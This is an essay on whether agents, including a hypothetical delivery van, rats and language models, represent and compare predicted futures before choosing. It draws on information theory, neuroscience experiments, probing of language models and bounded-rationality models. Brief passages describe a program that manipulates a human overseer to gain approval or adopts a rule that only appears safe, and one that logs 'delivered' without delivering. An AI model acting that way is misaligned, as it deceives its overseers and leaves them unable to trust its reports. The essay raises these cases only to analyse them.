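The 2025 theorem requires an agent with many goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates that an optimal policy for a single goal gives |S| log₂|A| bits of information about the environment, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies, so learning which one is optimal gives 20 bits.

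The proof starts with a uniform distribution over all possible sets of transition probabilities, which represents complete ignorance. We can divide this space into regions, one for each policy, where that policy is optimal. If the regions have equal volume and don't overlap, learning the optimal policy narrows the space to one of 1,048,576 regions, which provides log₂(1,048,576) = 20 bits of information.

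Harwood and colleagues show that the volumes are equal by swapping acts. If "left" is the best act in some state of an environment, exchanging the effects of "left" and "right" in that state produces an environment where "right" is best there and everything else is as before. Swaps like this turn the region of any policy into the region of any other, and they preserve volume because they only rearrange the transition probabilities.

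Harwood and colleagues also have to show that ties between policies are negligible. The difference in performance between two policies is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Any two policies differ in at least one state, and they construct an environment in which that difference affects the reward. The function is therefore not zero everywhere, so the set of environments in which the two policies tie has no volume.

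The result rests on several assumptions:

- the agent sees the full state, has no memory and always takes the same act in the same state;
- its policy is exactly optimal;
- the reward depends only on states, and at least two states have different rewards;
- the initial distribution over environments is uniform, or at least does not change when someone relabels the acts.

It holds whether the agent adds up rewards over a fixed period, discounts later rewards or maximises the long-run average. If the period is a single step, every state also has to be a possible starting point.

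Without the assumption about relabelling, 20 bits is only a maximum. If we already knew that the short road was better in every city, we would learn nothing from seeing an optimal courier take it. Twenty bits is also little information about an environment with 10 states and 4 acts, which has 360 independent transition probabilities, so the policy supplies about a twentieth of a bit for each.

The one-step case is consistent with the result of Richens and colleagues, who found that an optimal policy for one-step goals reveals nothing about any single transition probability. Learning that the long road beats the short one rules out half of all possible cities, which is one bit of information, but the probabilities on each road could still be nearly anything. That bit is about how the acts compare, which is all an agent needs to know to choose a single step.

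### From containing information to using it

Neither result shows that an agent whose policy contains information about its environment must consult predicted states when it chooses. Harwood and colleagues write that their result "makes no claims about the form or implementation" of an internal model. Richens and colleagues say that they prove a model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

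Suppose a switch is stuck on "left" in all ten states, and it happens to be in an environment where "left" is always the best of the four acts. Its policy is optimal, so an observer who learns this gains the full 20 bits. Those bits come from the observer's knowledge that the policy is optimal. The switch does not contain that knowledge, and the bits describe nothing inside it.

The theorem about either-or goals is harder to satisfy by luck, but a table could still do it. The environment with 20 states and 5 acts has 2,000 possible transitions, and 50 values of k for each make 100,000 questions. A table could list one first act for each question and 400 entries for getting from any state to any other. From a given starting point, it would do as well on these goals as any planner, because after the first act the agent only has to return to the right state and try again. Someone could fill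 in the table by running a look-ahead program once for each question, and then delete the program. The procedure would recover the same transition probabilities from the table as from the planner, although an agent using the table makes no predictions when it acts.

A defender of the claim could point out that predictions still explain the table's choices, because the table was compiled from them. The van's stored values, however, were learned by trial and error, using a rule that never used a transition probability. A policy can therefore incorporate information about the environment through its successes and failures, without predicting a state at any stage.

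The number of possible goals gives a better argument for prediction. The proof uses only simple goals, but the theorem's definition of competence covers all goals up to a given depth. In an environment with 20 states, there are about ten trillion sequences of ten states that an agent could be required to pass through without a detour. An either-or goal can offer a choice between any two of these sequences. No realistic table could store all the answers, so an agent that did well on every such goal would have to work out how likely each sequence was when it was given the goal, which is very close to step 2. However, this argument depends on practical limits on memory, which are not part of the theorem.

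An agent's picture of its environment can also be wrong. The theorem recovers the true transition probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. A courier with an out-of-date map might follow the four steps perfectly and still fail. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure would recover her map if her choices were nearly optimal according to it. But this version of the result assumes that she has a map, so it can't be evidence that she does.

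Handling a new goal is similar to adapting when the station's payment changes, and handling a changed environment is similar to adapting when the road closes. Richens and colleagues argue that changed environments require strictly more knowledge than new goals. Suppose jams and rain tend to occur together. To plan in an unchanged city, an agent needs to know how likely each combination is, but not whether the rain causes the jams. If someone clears the jams by other means, the agent needs to know that too. The distinction matters for the van's three programs because a successor representation can adapt to the new payment but not to the closed road. Experimenters have used similar changes to test rats and language models.

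### What the program ranks

The look-ahead program ranks places the van could reach. A program could rank other things instead, and the four-step claim covers only some of the possibilities. The forum post *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies them by assuming a sharp boundary between the agent and its environment. Environment states lie on one side and the agent's internal states on the other, while observations and actions cross the boundary. A utility function can apply to any of these four.

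For the van, the four could look like this:

- environment: the parcel is in the customer's hands;
- observation: the van's scanner reports a signature;
- internal state: the program's log has the entry "delivered";
- act: the van turned left.

A delivery, the evidence of it and the program's record of it usually agree, but they can differ. A program that ranks predicted observations could rank a forged signature as highly as a real one, much as a torpedo that homes in on sound can follow a noisy decoy. A program that ranks its own predicted internal states could give the top rank to a plan that writes "delivered" in the log without leaving the depot.

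The post's examples are more extreme. A paperclip maximiser ranks states of the universe by how many paperclips they contain, a "virtual reality bot" aims to build itself a perfect virtual environment, and a "happiness bot" values only being happy. A "twitch-bot" has no sensors and only one internal state, and values only twitching. The post also allows mixtures, such as people who want the best outcome for everyone but refuse to do certain things to get it. It describes weakness of will as a switch between kinds of utility function, in which a person ranks outcomes in some states of mind and acts out of habit in others.

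Someone who ranks outcomes must also decide how far ahead to look. The post cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's example of a machine choosing a chess move. A person could have a preference about the move itself (castling looks best), about its consequences (keeping the bishop), about the result of the game, or about what winning would do for their life. The preference about the move itself requires no prediction, and each one after it requires a longer prediction than the one before.

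Twitch-bot is therefore a counterexample to the claim that all ranking involves predicted states. It compares twitching with not twitching and picks the one with more utility, without using step 2. People who keep a promise because it's a promise may choose similarly, though they still need to predict which acts would keep it.

An agent can also rank decision rules instead of individual acts. A program that ranks acts by how much approval they would bring from a human overseer has an incentive to manipulate the overseer. The post contrasts this with a program that looks for the decision rule the overseer would approve of most, where a rule that openly involved manipulation would score badly. The post adds that the program might still settle on a rule that only appears safe.

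An outside observer may be unable to tell what an agent ranks. The post shows that any agent which ranks decision rules has a twin that ranks acts. In each internal state, the twin gives high utility to whatever act the best decision rule would produce, and less to every other act. The two agents are "behaviorally identical but mechanistically distinct". We could do the same for the van by assigning a utility of 1 to turning left at the depot and 0 to turning right, and then describe any of the three programs as ranking acts. That description would fit the look-ahead program's behaviour only until the road closed.

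## A rat at a fork and a language model with two paths

Anyone can open the van's program and check whether it compares predicted places. A rat's brain and a large language model contain no readable list of steps, so researchers have to infer from behaviour, recordings and interventions whether either one represents the futures it chooses among. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, divides the problem into three parts:

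- content: the agent has internal information about possible later states;
- processing: something in the agent builds, updates or transforms that information;
- guidance: the information helps to cause the act.

Content, processing and guidance each need their own evidence. If the van's program has a file containing the word "station", it has content, but a programmer may have typed the word in, so the file isn't evidence of processing. A program could also work out where each turn leads and show the results on a dashboard while a separate table of stored values did the steering, in which case it would have content and processing without guidance. Guidance can also occur without processing at the time of choice. For example, a system that uses a successor representation steers by predictions it stored earlier.

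### Changing what the food is worth

The classic behavioural test of guidance is outcome devaluation. A rat first learns two acts that bring different rewards, such as pulling a chain for one food and pressing a lever for another. The experimenter then makes one of the foods less attractive. *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference* (Solway and Botvinick, 2012) lists three ways to do this: let the rat eat its fill of that food, pair the food with illness, or change the rat's motivational state, for example by making it thirsty. When the rat can choose again, it quickly shifts away from the act that used to bring the devalued food.

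Experimenters usually deliver no food during the test, so the rat can't learn from new results that the lever has become a poor choice. A habit would continue as before, because nothing has weakened the link between seeing the lever and pressing it. A rat that felt full or ill might do less of everything, but a rat that presses the lever less and still pulls the chain must be distinguishing between the two foods.

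Solway and Botvinick therefore count the shift as goal-directed rather than habitual. In a related test, the food starts to arrive whether or not the rat presses the lever, and the rat presses less often.

The same reasoning applies to sequences of actions. In an experiment by Ostlund and colleagues that Solway and Botvinick describe, rats received sucrose for pressing the right lever and then the left, and polycose, another carbohydrate, for pressing them in the reverse order. After the rats had eaten their fill of one food, they tended to perform the sequence that produced the other. Both sequences consist of the same two presses, so a preference for one lever could not explain the result.

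These experiments are good evidence of guidance, because changing a food's value changes which act the rat performs. They are much weaker evidence about processing, because the van with a successor representation also adapted when the station's payment fell, without computing any routes that morning.

Blocking a path is a harder test, and Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a version of it in 1930. Their maze had three paths to the food, from short to long, and the first two shared a final stretch. When a barrier blocked only the first path, the rats tended to take the second. When the barrier was on the shared stretch, they tended to take the third. A rat that just tried its next favourite path would have taken the second both times. If the barrier was new to the rat, its stored predictions could not have included it, so the rat must have done some processing after meeting the barrier.

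Content can also exist long before it guides anything. In an experiment by Hugh Blodgett, rats ran a maze for several sessions without finding food at the exit. Once they found food there, they immediately entered fewer blind alleys. They had apparently learned the layout earlier, when they had little reason to use it.

### Working backwards from reward

Solway and Botvinick also proposed a theory of how the brain makes goal-directed choices. It compares planning to vision, as the LessWrong post on causal mirrors does, but in their theory the brain decides by working backwards through a model of how situations, plans, acts and outcomes produce reward. It assumes that the reward has occurred and infers which act would best explain it.

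Botvinick and An (2008), in *Goal-directed decision making in prefrontal cortex*, had worked out an earlier version in detail. They replaced the size of a reward with the probability of a yes-or-no variable u:

p(u = 1 | s) = ½ [R(s) / r_max + 1]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, and r_max is the largest reward in absolute value. In their first simulation, the left lever brings a food worth 2 and the right a food worth 1, so the probability of u = 1 is 1 after a left press and 0.75 after a right press.

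If the model starts with no preference, each lever has a probability of 0.5. It then assumes that u = 1 and applies Bayes' rule:

p(left | u = 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.57

The model then repeats the calculation starting from 0.57, which gives 0.64, then 0.70, and about 0.95 after ten rounds. Botvinick and An proved that the probability of the best policy approaches 1. When they set the value of the left lever's food to zero, that lever's probability of producing u = 1 fell to 0.5, and the model switched to the right lever. Starting again from equal probabilities, the probability of choosing the left lever would fall to 0.4 after one round and about 0.02 after ten. Similar simulations reproduced Blodgett's and Tolman's results.

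This procedure partly answers the commitment question, because repeating it turns a modest advantage into near certainty. (If two foods were equally good, both levers would stay at 0.5 forever.) But the behaviour reveals little about the processing behind it. Botvinick and An describe two other ways to use the same network. One specifies a desired outcome and infers the acts that lead to it, while the other evaluates particular plans and compares them. All three methods could produce a shift away from a devalued food, but only the comparison of plans follows the four steps literally.

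### Pausing at a junction

Rats sometimes stop at a junction and turn towards one path and then the other before they run. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error, because the rat is thought to try the paths without taking them, and many have treated it as a sign of deliberation. Sion points out that we can't tell from a pause what computation is behind it, and that a rat could represent the future without visibly hesitating. A rat that turns its head might also be looking for a landmark. The behaviour alone therefore doesn't establish content, processing or guidance.

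Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, studied brain activity at such junctions. They recorded from CA3, part of the hippocampus, which is a brain structure important for memory and navigation. Many CA3 neurons are place cells, which fire mostly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings.

The rats ran on two mazes, which Johnson (2008) describes in more detail in his thesis *On the use of cognitive maps*. One had four T-shaped junctions in a row, with food on only one side in each session. Six rats ran 21 sessions on new versions of this maze. At the start of a session, they were no more likely to finish a lap without an error than if they had guessed, but they improved quickly over the first laps. The other maze had a single junction, and a tone on the approach told the rat which side would have food. Two rats learned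 this task over 15 sessions.

To see what the recordings can show, we need to know how researchers turn spikes, the brief electrical signals of neurons, into places. They first record how often each cell fires at each location. They then take a short window of time and ask which location would make the observed spikes most probable. This is again Bayes' rule:

p(location | spikes) ∝ p(location) × p(spikes | location)

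Suppose three cells each fire an average of 20 times a second in their preferred area and once a second elsewhere. One cell's preferred area is the approach to the junction, another's is the left arm, and the third's is the right arm. The rat is standing on the approach. In a 40-millisecond window, the left-arm cell fires once and the others are silent. If the three areas are equally probable beforehand and the cells fire randomly and independently, the decoder gives the left arm a probability of 0.91, even though the rat has not moved.

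In Johnson and Redish's recordings, the decoded position swept ahead of the rat at decision points, "first down one path and then the other". The sweeps went ahead of the rat more often than behind it. A 2008 blog post on *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal* describes an example in which the clearest part lasted from about 120 to 280 milliseconds. When researchers examine a cell alone, its firing outside its usual area can look like noise. Johnson found that much of this apparent noise formed coherent patterns across many cells.

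He also found that the forward sweeps tended to accompany vicarious trial and error, and depended on the task and the rat's experience. This makes the idea of an inner trial more plausible. But the decoded position can differ from the rat's actual location even when the rat has no turn to choose. In one of Johnson's examples, a rat sat at a feeder while its decoded position moved through the whole maze in 220 milliseconds, which took the rat 10 to 12 seconds to run.

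The sweeps are strong evidence of content about both paths, including the one the rat will not take. Their order in time also suggests processing, although a sweep could either replay a stored sequence or build a new one. The sweeps do not establish guidance, because recording a sweep does not show whether the rat would have turned differently without it. A decoded position also does not show how much the rat values the food at the end of the path.

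### Do the sweeps affect the turn?

According to Nautilus' *In brain waves scientists see neurons juggle possible futures*, Johnson and Redish had not tested whether the left and right paths appeared in a systematic order. A group at the University of California, San Francisco, later found that the paths alternated in step with theta, a regular rhythm of hippocampal activity, with left in one cycle and right in the next, though not always perfectly. Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths* reports that this alternation grew stronger as rats approached the decision point, but did not appear to control directly which path they chose.

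Other studies relate brain activity more closely to the path the rat takes. A 2021 study, *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, found many cells that fired more on journeys to one side than to the other. On outbound trips, these made up about 35 per cent of cells in CA1, another region of the hippocampus, and 21 per cent in the prefrontal cortex. A decoder could predict the rat's current choice well above chance while the rat was still on the central stem, which both journeys shared.

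*Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* (2022) describes an experiment in which rats waited in a start box before running to one of three sand wells. About 64 per cent of the cells active in the box represented outward paths, while fewer than 4 per cent were active only on the way back. On one trial, early activity in the box corresponded to the correct well and the path to it.

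These results connect the content with the choice, but they don't show that the content caused the choice. A decoder could also predict a left turn if the rat had already decided to turn left and its neurons reflected that decision.

Only precise interventions could separate these possibilities. The 2023 mouse study *Optogenetic frequency scrambling of hippocampal theta oscillations dissociates working memory retrieval* used light to disturb the theta rhythm. In one task, the mice had to notice that an object was in a new place. Mice whose rhythm was scrambled while they tried to remember had a recognition score of 0.47, compared with 0.61 for control mice. Scrambling the rhythm while mice first learned the layout had no such effect. This supports a role for theta in using memories, but the experimenters altered a whole rhythm, and the task did not involve choosing between two predicted paths.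 According to its title, the study also dissociated retrieval from the hippocampus's spatial and temporal codes, so the memory loss may not have come from damage to the represented places.

Another approach is to choose when a trial begins. *Using synchronized brain rhythms to bias memory-guided decisions* (2024) found that rats made more correct choices when trials began during strong theta synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus. The experimenters expected no benefit in a second task, where the texture of the floor indicated the correct turn, because earlier work had suggested that well-trained rats do not need this brain circuit for it. Synchrony helped there too. The three rats in this test could have benefited from a general state of readiness, without using a sweep down either path.

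The regular alternation may also have a simpler origin. Recent work suggests that activity in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region closely connected to the hippocampus, alternates spontaneously between left and right. In *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning-Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) modelled this activity in a T-shaped maze, applied standard Bayesian decoding to it, and obtained sequences that alternated between the two arms. They also analysed existing simultaneous recordings and found that the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus were tightly coupled, with coordinated left–right alternation.

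This makes the alternation weaker evidence of deliberation. In a T-shaped maze, a signal that regularly points left and then right will tend to match one arm and then the other, even if the rat is not comparing them. The rat might still use the signal to choose, much as a person can use a regular scan of the road to spot a turning. But the alternation alone would no longer be evidence that the rat had produced the two futures in order to choose between them.

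To test directly whether sweeps guide choices, an experimenter would change what a single sweep represented, leave the rest of the rat's brain activity alone, and see whether the rat turned the other way. None of these experiments did that. The devaluation experiments show that represented outcomes guide a rat's choices, and the recordings show that its hippocampus represents paths ahead, but it remains uncertain whether those represented paths guide its choices.

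### The path a language model didn't choose

Sion looked for comparable content in Gemma-4-31B-it, an openly available language model. Each prompt described a small network of places, with two initial actions, A and B, that led along separate branches to different rewards. The model had to answer with the letter of the better action. In a separate check, it correctly answered all 60 problems with two-step paths and 48 of 60 with four-step paths. Three other models had failed an earlier screening because they did little better than chance.

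Just before the model answered, Sion recorded its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. He then trained a probe, a small separate program, to identify from these activations the second place on the branch the model was about to reject. The probe chose from six candidates. Each problem had two versions, which differed in the rejected branch but had the same best action, and the probe succeeded only if it was right on both. Independent random guesses would succeed on 1 pair in 36, or about 0.028.

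Sion kept 293 pairs aside for one final test, on which the probe's paired accuracy was 0.020, or about 6 successes. A baseline that used seven features of the prompt and the model's answer, but no activations, reached 0.195, or about 57. He had decided in advance that the probe must beat four baselines, and it beat only one. The comparison also revealed a problem with the target, because simple clues in the text helped identify a place on the rejected path.

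The low score turned out to be weak evidence about the model. The probe represented each candidate by its name, without the context in which the model had read it. It could not reliably identify even the first place on the chosen branch, which the prompt stated outright. Other decoders could read the model's choice from the activations with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy, so the activations clearly contained useful information that this probe extracted poorly.

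Sion therefore gave the probe the model's activations as it processed each candidate's name. The probe's paired accuracy on the rejected place rose to 0.69 in the best version, but this result was misleading too, because the second step had only two places, one on each branch. A decoder that could identify the chosen place could also identify the other without any information about the rejected path.

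The van's map has the same weakness. An observer who reads "bridge" in the van's program and knows that the tunnel is the only alternative can name the tunnel as the rejected place. Sion tested this strategy by predicting the chosen place and then naming the other one. It succeeded on 81.8% of the pairs, compared with 68.8% for the direct decoder.

### Removing the easy answer

To block elimination, Sion added a fork to each branch after its first place. On the rejected branch, one continuation led to a reward and the other to a dead end of the same length. He then made a twin of each problem in which the two continuations swapped roles. The better first action, the list of places and the number of times each name appeared all stayed the same. Knowing the chosen path no longer revealed which continuation of the rejected branch led to the reward.

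In the most informative version, the lines that differed between the twins came after both candidate names in the prompt. A model of this kind processes each word using only the words before it, so the activations at those names were exactly the same in both twins. A decoder that used only those activations and the model's choice would have to predict the same continuation for both twins. It would be right for only one twin, so its accuracy could not exceed 0.5. A decoder could do better only by also using the activations just before the answer.

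Sion compared the decoder's accuracy on individual problems with 0.5, the level expected by chance, and treated each family of related problems as one unit. He had first planned to compare the fraction of twin pairs in which both predictions were right with 0.25. But a decoder with no information about the rewards could still always predict different continuations for the two twins, and it would then get both right half the time and both wrong half the time. In simulations, such a decoder passed the original test every time, so he changed the test before collecting the data.

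The first run was uninformative about the rejected path because the probe again failed a basic check. It identified the first place on the chosen branch only 39.9 per cent of the time, and Sion had required 80 per cent. After he added more problems and selected a better layer, this figure rose to 88.6 per cent. The probe also identified the continuation of the chosen path with an accuracy of 0.756.

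For the rejected continuation, the probe's accuracy was 0.521 over 141 contributing families (p = 0.18). A probe with no real information would score at least this high about 18 per cent of the time. This result is not convincing evidence of content about the unchosen path, but for several reasons it does not show that such content is absent.

The probe could miss information in a form it was not built to detect, even though it passed its checks on the chosen path. It might also miss a small effect. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 families would have only about a 35 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02, and he decided not to run it. The result applies to one model and one family of problems, and only to cases where the model chose correctly.

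The timing of the measurement also matters. Just before it answers, the model may already have followed both paths and kept only the conclusion that A was better. In the earlier experiments, a linear decoder could read the difference between the two branches' rewards from the activations, with a score of about 0.93. That difference is enough to rank the actions without the names of the places on the losing path.

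When the lines that differed between the twins came before the candidate names, accuracy rose to 0.703 over 118 families. The activations at the names could then differ between the twins, but a decoder that used only those activations scored 0.445, so the higher score depended on combining them with the activations before the answer. Sion treats this result as exploratory, and it would show at most what information the activations contain. A model could find the rewarded continuation without a forward sweep, for example by tracing the path backwards from the reward.

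### Keeping a second answer available

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found stronger signs of unused paths, although in very different models. They trained small language models to find a route between two fixed points in a network, given a list of its connections in random order. To study unused paths, they used problems with two correct routes and a decoy, all three of which had no places in common with one another.

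The researchers used another neural network to compress all the activations from the prompt into one of a limited set of codes, and did the same for whole paths. They then counted how often the codes occurred together to estimate the mutual information between activations and paths. The key measure was the ratio of the information about the correct path that the model did not produce to the information about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the activations contained more information about the unused correct path.

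| Paths and training | Information ratio | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Short, predicting one word ahead | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short, predicting several words ahead | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long, predicting one word ahead | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long, predicting several words ahead | 1.82 | 85% |

Short paths had four places and long paths had six, including the start and the goal. The "words" in these problems were numbers that stood for places. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues calculated the ratios only for problems that the model solved.

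Simple elimination seems unlikely to explain these ratios. Neither the unused path nor the decoy shares places with the path the model produced, so knowing that path should rule out places on both about equally. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about which other path is correct. But that information might just describe how the network is connected. It could also come from training, since a model that has to predict the next word well should give some probability to the first step of each correct path.

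This result may also differ from Sion's because the unused path here was as correct as the other, so both remained reasonable continuations. In Sion's problems the rejected branch was worse, and a model could discard it after identifying it as worse.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also measured how far ahead the prompt's activations carried information about the output. When the models produced sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information with later steps fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten words. It fell more slowly in the path-finding problems. For short paths, the activations contained more information about the second intermediate place than the first, which would make sense if the model worked backwards from the goal. This suggests processing, but the researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the model would choose another path.

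Anthropic researchers made that kind of intervention in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku writing rhyming couplets. In their best-known example, the first line ended with "grab it", and the model usually ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to particular concepts. They found that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active before the model had written any of the second line.

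When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a line that ended with "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though that word did not rhyme. The features therefore represented a possible line ending and helped determine the words before it. This is evidence of both content and guidance, which neither Sion's probe nor the mutual information between codes could provide.

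The intervention gives less evidence about how the model chose between the rhymes. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both available, but the model may not have predicted a complete line for each and compared the results. It might have retrieved several rhymes, selected the one most strongly linked to the first line, and then written towards it. In that case the planned word would work like the reference value in a feedback device, except that the model would have set it itself.

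## A chooser that pays for information

At each junction the van's look-ahead program evaluates every act and takes the best one, without accounting for the computation this requires. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, point out that a predator would catch an antelope that stopped to compare every escape route. Their model therefore penalizes the agent for deliberating.

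They treat a decision as a change from one probability distribution over options to another. The prior, p₀(a), gives the chance that the agent would take each act without deliberating. The final distribution, p(a), gives the chance after deliberating. The best final distribution maximises

Σ p(a) · U(a) − (1/β) · Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / p₀(a)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the relative entropy between the final distribution and the prior, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It grows as the agent departs further from its habits, and each nat subtracts 1/β units of utility from the total. The expression has the same form as free energy in physics, so the approach is often called free-energy bounded rationality.

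Ortega and Braun derive this cost from three assumptions about narrowing down a set of possibilities: the cost depends only on how probable the narrower set is, a less probable set costs more, and the costs of successive steps add up. Only a logarithmic function of the probability meets all three assumptions.

The assumption about adding up seems to me the most doubtful. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, picture deliberation as trying points at random until one hits a target. A target with probability 1/8 takes eight tries on average, which their formula counts as 3 bits. A target with probability 1/64 takes 64 tries and counts as 6 bits, so the number of bits only doubles when the number of tries grows eightfold. A courier who loses money for every minute she spends searching would need a different formula. The paper leaves the link between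 bits and computing time and memory for later research.

### The best compromise

To find the best final distribution, define

p\*(a) = p₀(a) · exp(βU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(a) · exp(βU(a))

Taking logarithms gives U(a) = (1/β) · (ln [p\*(a) / p₀(a)] + ln Z). If we substitute this into the expression above, the prior cancels and leaves

(1/β) · ln Z − (1/β) · Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / p\*(a)]

The remaining sum is the relative entropy between p and p\*, which is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. The best p is therefore p\*, which is the softmax rule weighted by the prior.

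Suppose a courier, Ana, can reach a customer by a short road, a long road or a back road. Her prior probabilities of taking them, set by habit, are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On this trip the roads' utilities (U) are 1, 2 and 0, and β is 1. Multiplying each prior probability by exp(βU) gives 1.36, 2.22 and 0.20, which add up to 3.78. Dividing by that total gives final probabilities of about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

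| β | Short road | Long road | Back road | Information used (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.92 | under 0.01 | 0.88 |
| ∞ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |

As β approaches zero, the penalty for using information grows so large that Ana keeps to her habits. As β approaches infinity, the penalty disappears and she always takes the best road, as expected utility theory requires. At β = 1, deliberating raises her expected utility from 1.10 to 1.53, and subtracting the penalty of 0.21 leaves 1.33. Making sure of the long road would raise her expected utility to 2, but the penalty of 1.20 would leave 0.80, less than the 1.10 she gets without deliberating.

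The prior also makes the result less sensitive to how we list the options. Some economic models of noisy choice in games use the same rule with equal priors. With equal priors in place of her habits, Ana would take the long road with probability 0.67, but listing its two lanes as separate options would raise that to 0.80. In Ortega and Braun's model, the two lanes share the long road's prior of 0.3, so the probability that she takes that road stays at 0.59.

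### Searching without comparing

If Ana had to calculate this compromise before choosing, the calculation would also take effort, which she would have to weigh in turn, and so on without end. Ortega and Braun avoid this regress by assuming that the agent can't reason about its own limits. It searches at random until its resources run out, and an observer assigns the probabilities. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) makes the same point about interrupted planning, which looks from outside as if it were optimising the free energy.

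However, a fairly simple mechanism could produce the same probabilities. Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure in which Ana thinks of one road at a time, drawn at random according to her prior. She accepts it with probability exp(β(U − U\*)), where U\* is her aspiration level, equal to the utility of the best road. If she rejects it, she draws again. At β = 1 she always accepts the long road, but accepts the short road only 37 per cent of the time and the back road 14 per cent. She needs about two tries on average, and her choices have exactly the same probabilities as before, 0.36 for the short road, 0.59 for the long road and 0.05 for the back road.

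This procedure differs from the four-step claim more than the formula suggests. Ana judges each road against a fixed standard, without listing her options or comparing one road with another. The ranking appears only in the statistics of many trips. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of choice satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough.

Ana needs some idea of how good the best road is. If she aims for a utility of 3 when the best road offers 2, her choice probabilities stay the same, but she needs 5.3 tries on average. If she aims for 1, she accepts the short road as readily as the long one. The procedure also models how long deliberation takes, which van Gelder found missing from utility theories. At β = 3, Ana needs about three tries instead of two.

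### Telling value from habit

Another courier, Ben, finds all three roads equally good, but his prior probabilities are 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Equal utilities multiply every prior probability by the same factor, so his final distribution is the same as his prior and he uses no information. His final distribution is also the same as Ana's, so we couldn't tell from any number of their trips under these conditions that Ana favours the long road because it is better and Ben because he usually takes it.

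Many other couriers would fit the same record. One with no habits, who starts with a probability of one third for each road, would match it if her utilities were 1.92, 2.41 and 0. Doubling all of Ana's utilities and halving β would not change her choices either. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge more generally in a footnote that someone can always construct an objective that a given policy optimises.

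Offering a bonus doesn't distinguish Ana from Ben either. If the firm adds 1 to the utility of the back road, the odds of taking it rise by a factor of about 2.7 for both couriers, and their choices still match. The firm can work out β from the size of the shift, because β determines how strongly a known gain affects the odds.

Time pressure is more informative. Grau-Moya, Krüger and Braun (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Relations for Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments*, analyse a search that stops after a fixed number of tries. If the agent has accepted nothing by then, it chooses according to the prior. With only one try, Ana would take the roads with probabilities 0.43, 0.45 and 0.12. Ben accepts whatever comes to mind first, so hurrying him doesn't change his probabilities, and he should decide faster than Ana when neither is in a hurry.

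If the firm made the three roads equally good instead of adding a bonus to one, Ana would go back to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Ben would carry on as before. This resembles the devaluation experiments with rats.

These tests work only if the prior and β stay the same when the experimenter changes something else. Ortega and Braun allow both to change with the set of options, and suggest that a context-dependent β may help explain the choices in Allais's problem. People's β may vary in this way, but if it could take a new value for every choice, the model would be very hard to refute.

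### When a habit is worth having

The model takes the prior as given, but some priors serve an agent better than others. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) shows that the prior with the best average results over many situations is the agent's own average behaviour. With that prior, the average amount of information the agent must process equals the mutual information between what it observes and what it does, so it processes information only to make its actions depend on its circumstances.

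Christopher Sims developed a parallel theory in economics, called rational inattention, to explain why people respond only partly to freely available news. It also puts a penalty on mutual information, in this case between the state of the world and the signal people act on. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) applies Ortega and Braun's version to economics, using relative entropy from a prior as the penalty for acquiring information.

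Suppose Ana has only two roads, the better one is worth 1 more than the other, and β is 1. If each road is better on half of all mornings, she should learn just enough to take the better road 73 per cent of the time, which uses 0.16 bits. If the short road is better on nine mornings in ten, she should take it every day and never check. Her behaviour would then look like habit, although it is the best choice once the attention needed to check is weighed against the benefit. In the dual-process view, a habit comes from past rewards, whether or not it is worth keeping.

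### Routes that need less steering

A trip usually involves more than one decision. Tishby and Polani's *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* compares a sequence of actions to a coded message. If every junction were a roundabout, a driver would decide at each exit whether to leave or stay on, so a route through town could be written as a string of bits.

Their measure, information-to-go, compares the future that follows an act with a prior in which every later state and act is independent of the others. It builds up one step at a time:

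I(s, a) = E { log [p(s′ | s, a) / p̂(s′)] + log [π(a′ | s′) / π̂(a′)] + I(s′, a′) }

Here E is the average over possible futures, and the hats mark the prior. The first term measures how much the act narrows down the next state, and the second measures how much the next act depends on that state. The agent minimises information-to-go minus β times its expected future reward, and its best policy is again a prior multiplied by an exponential.

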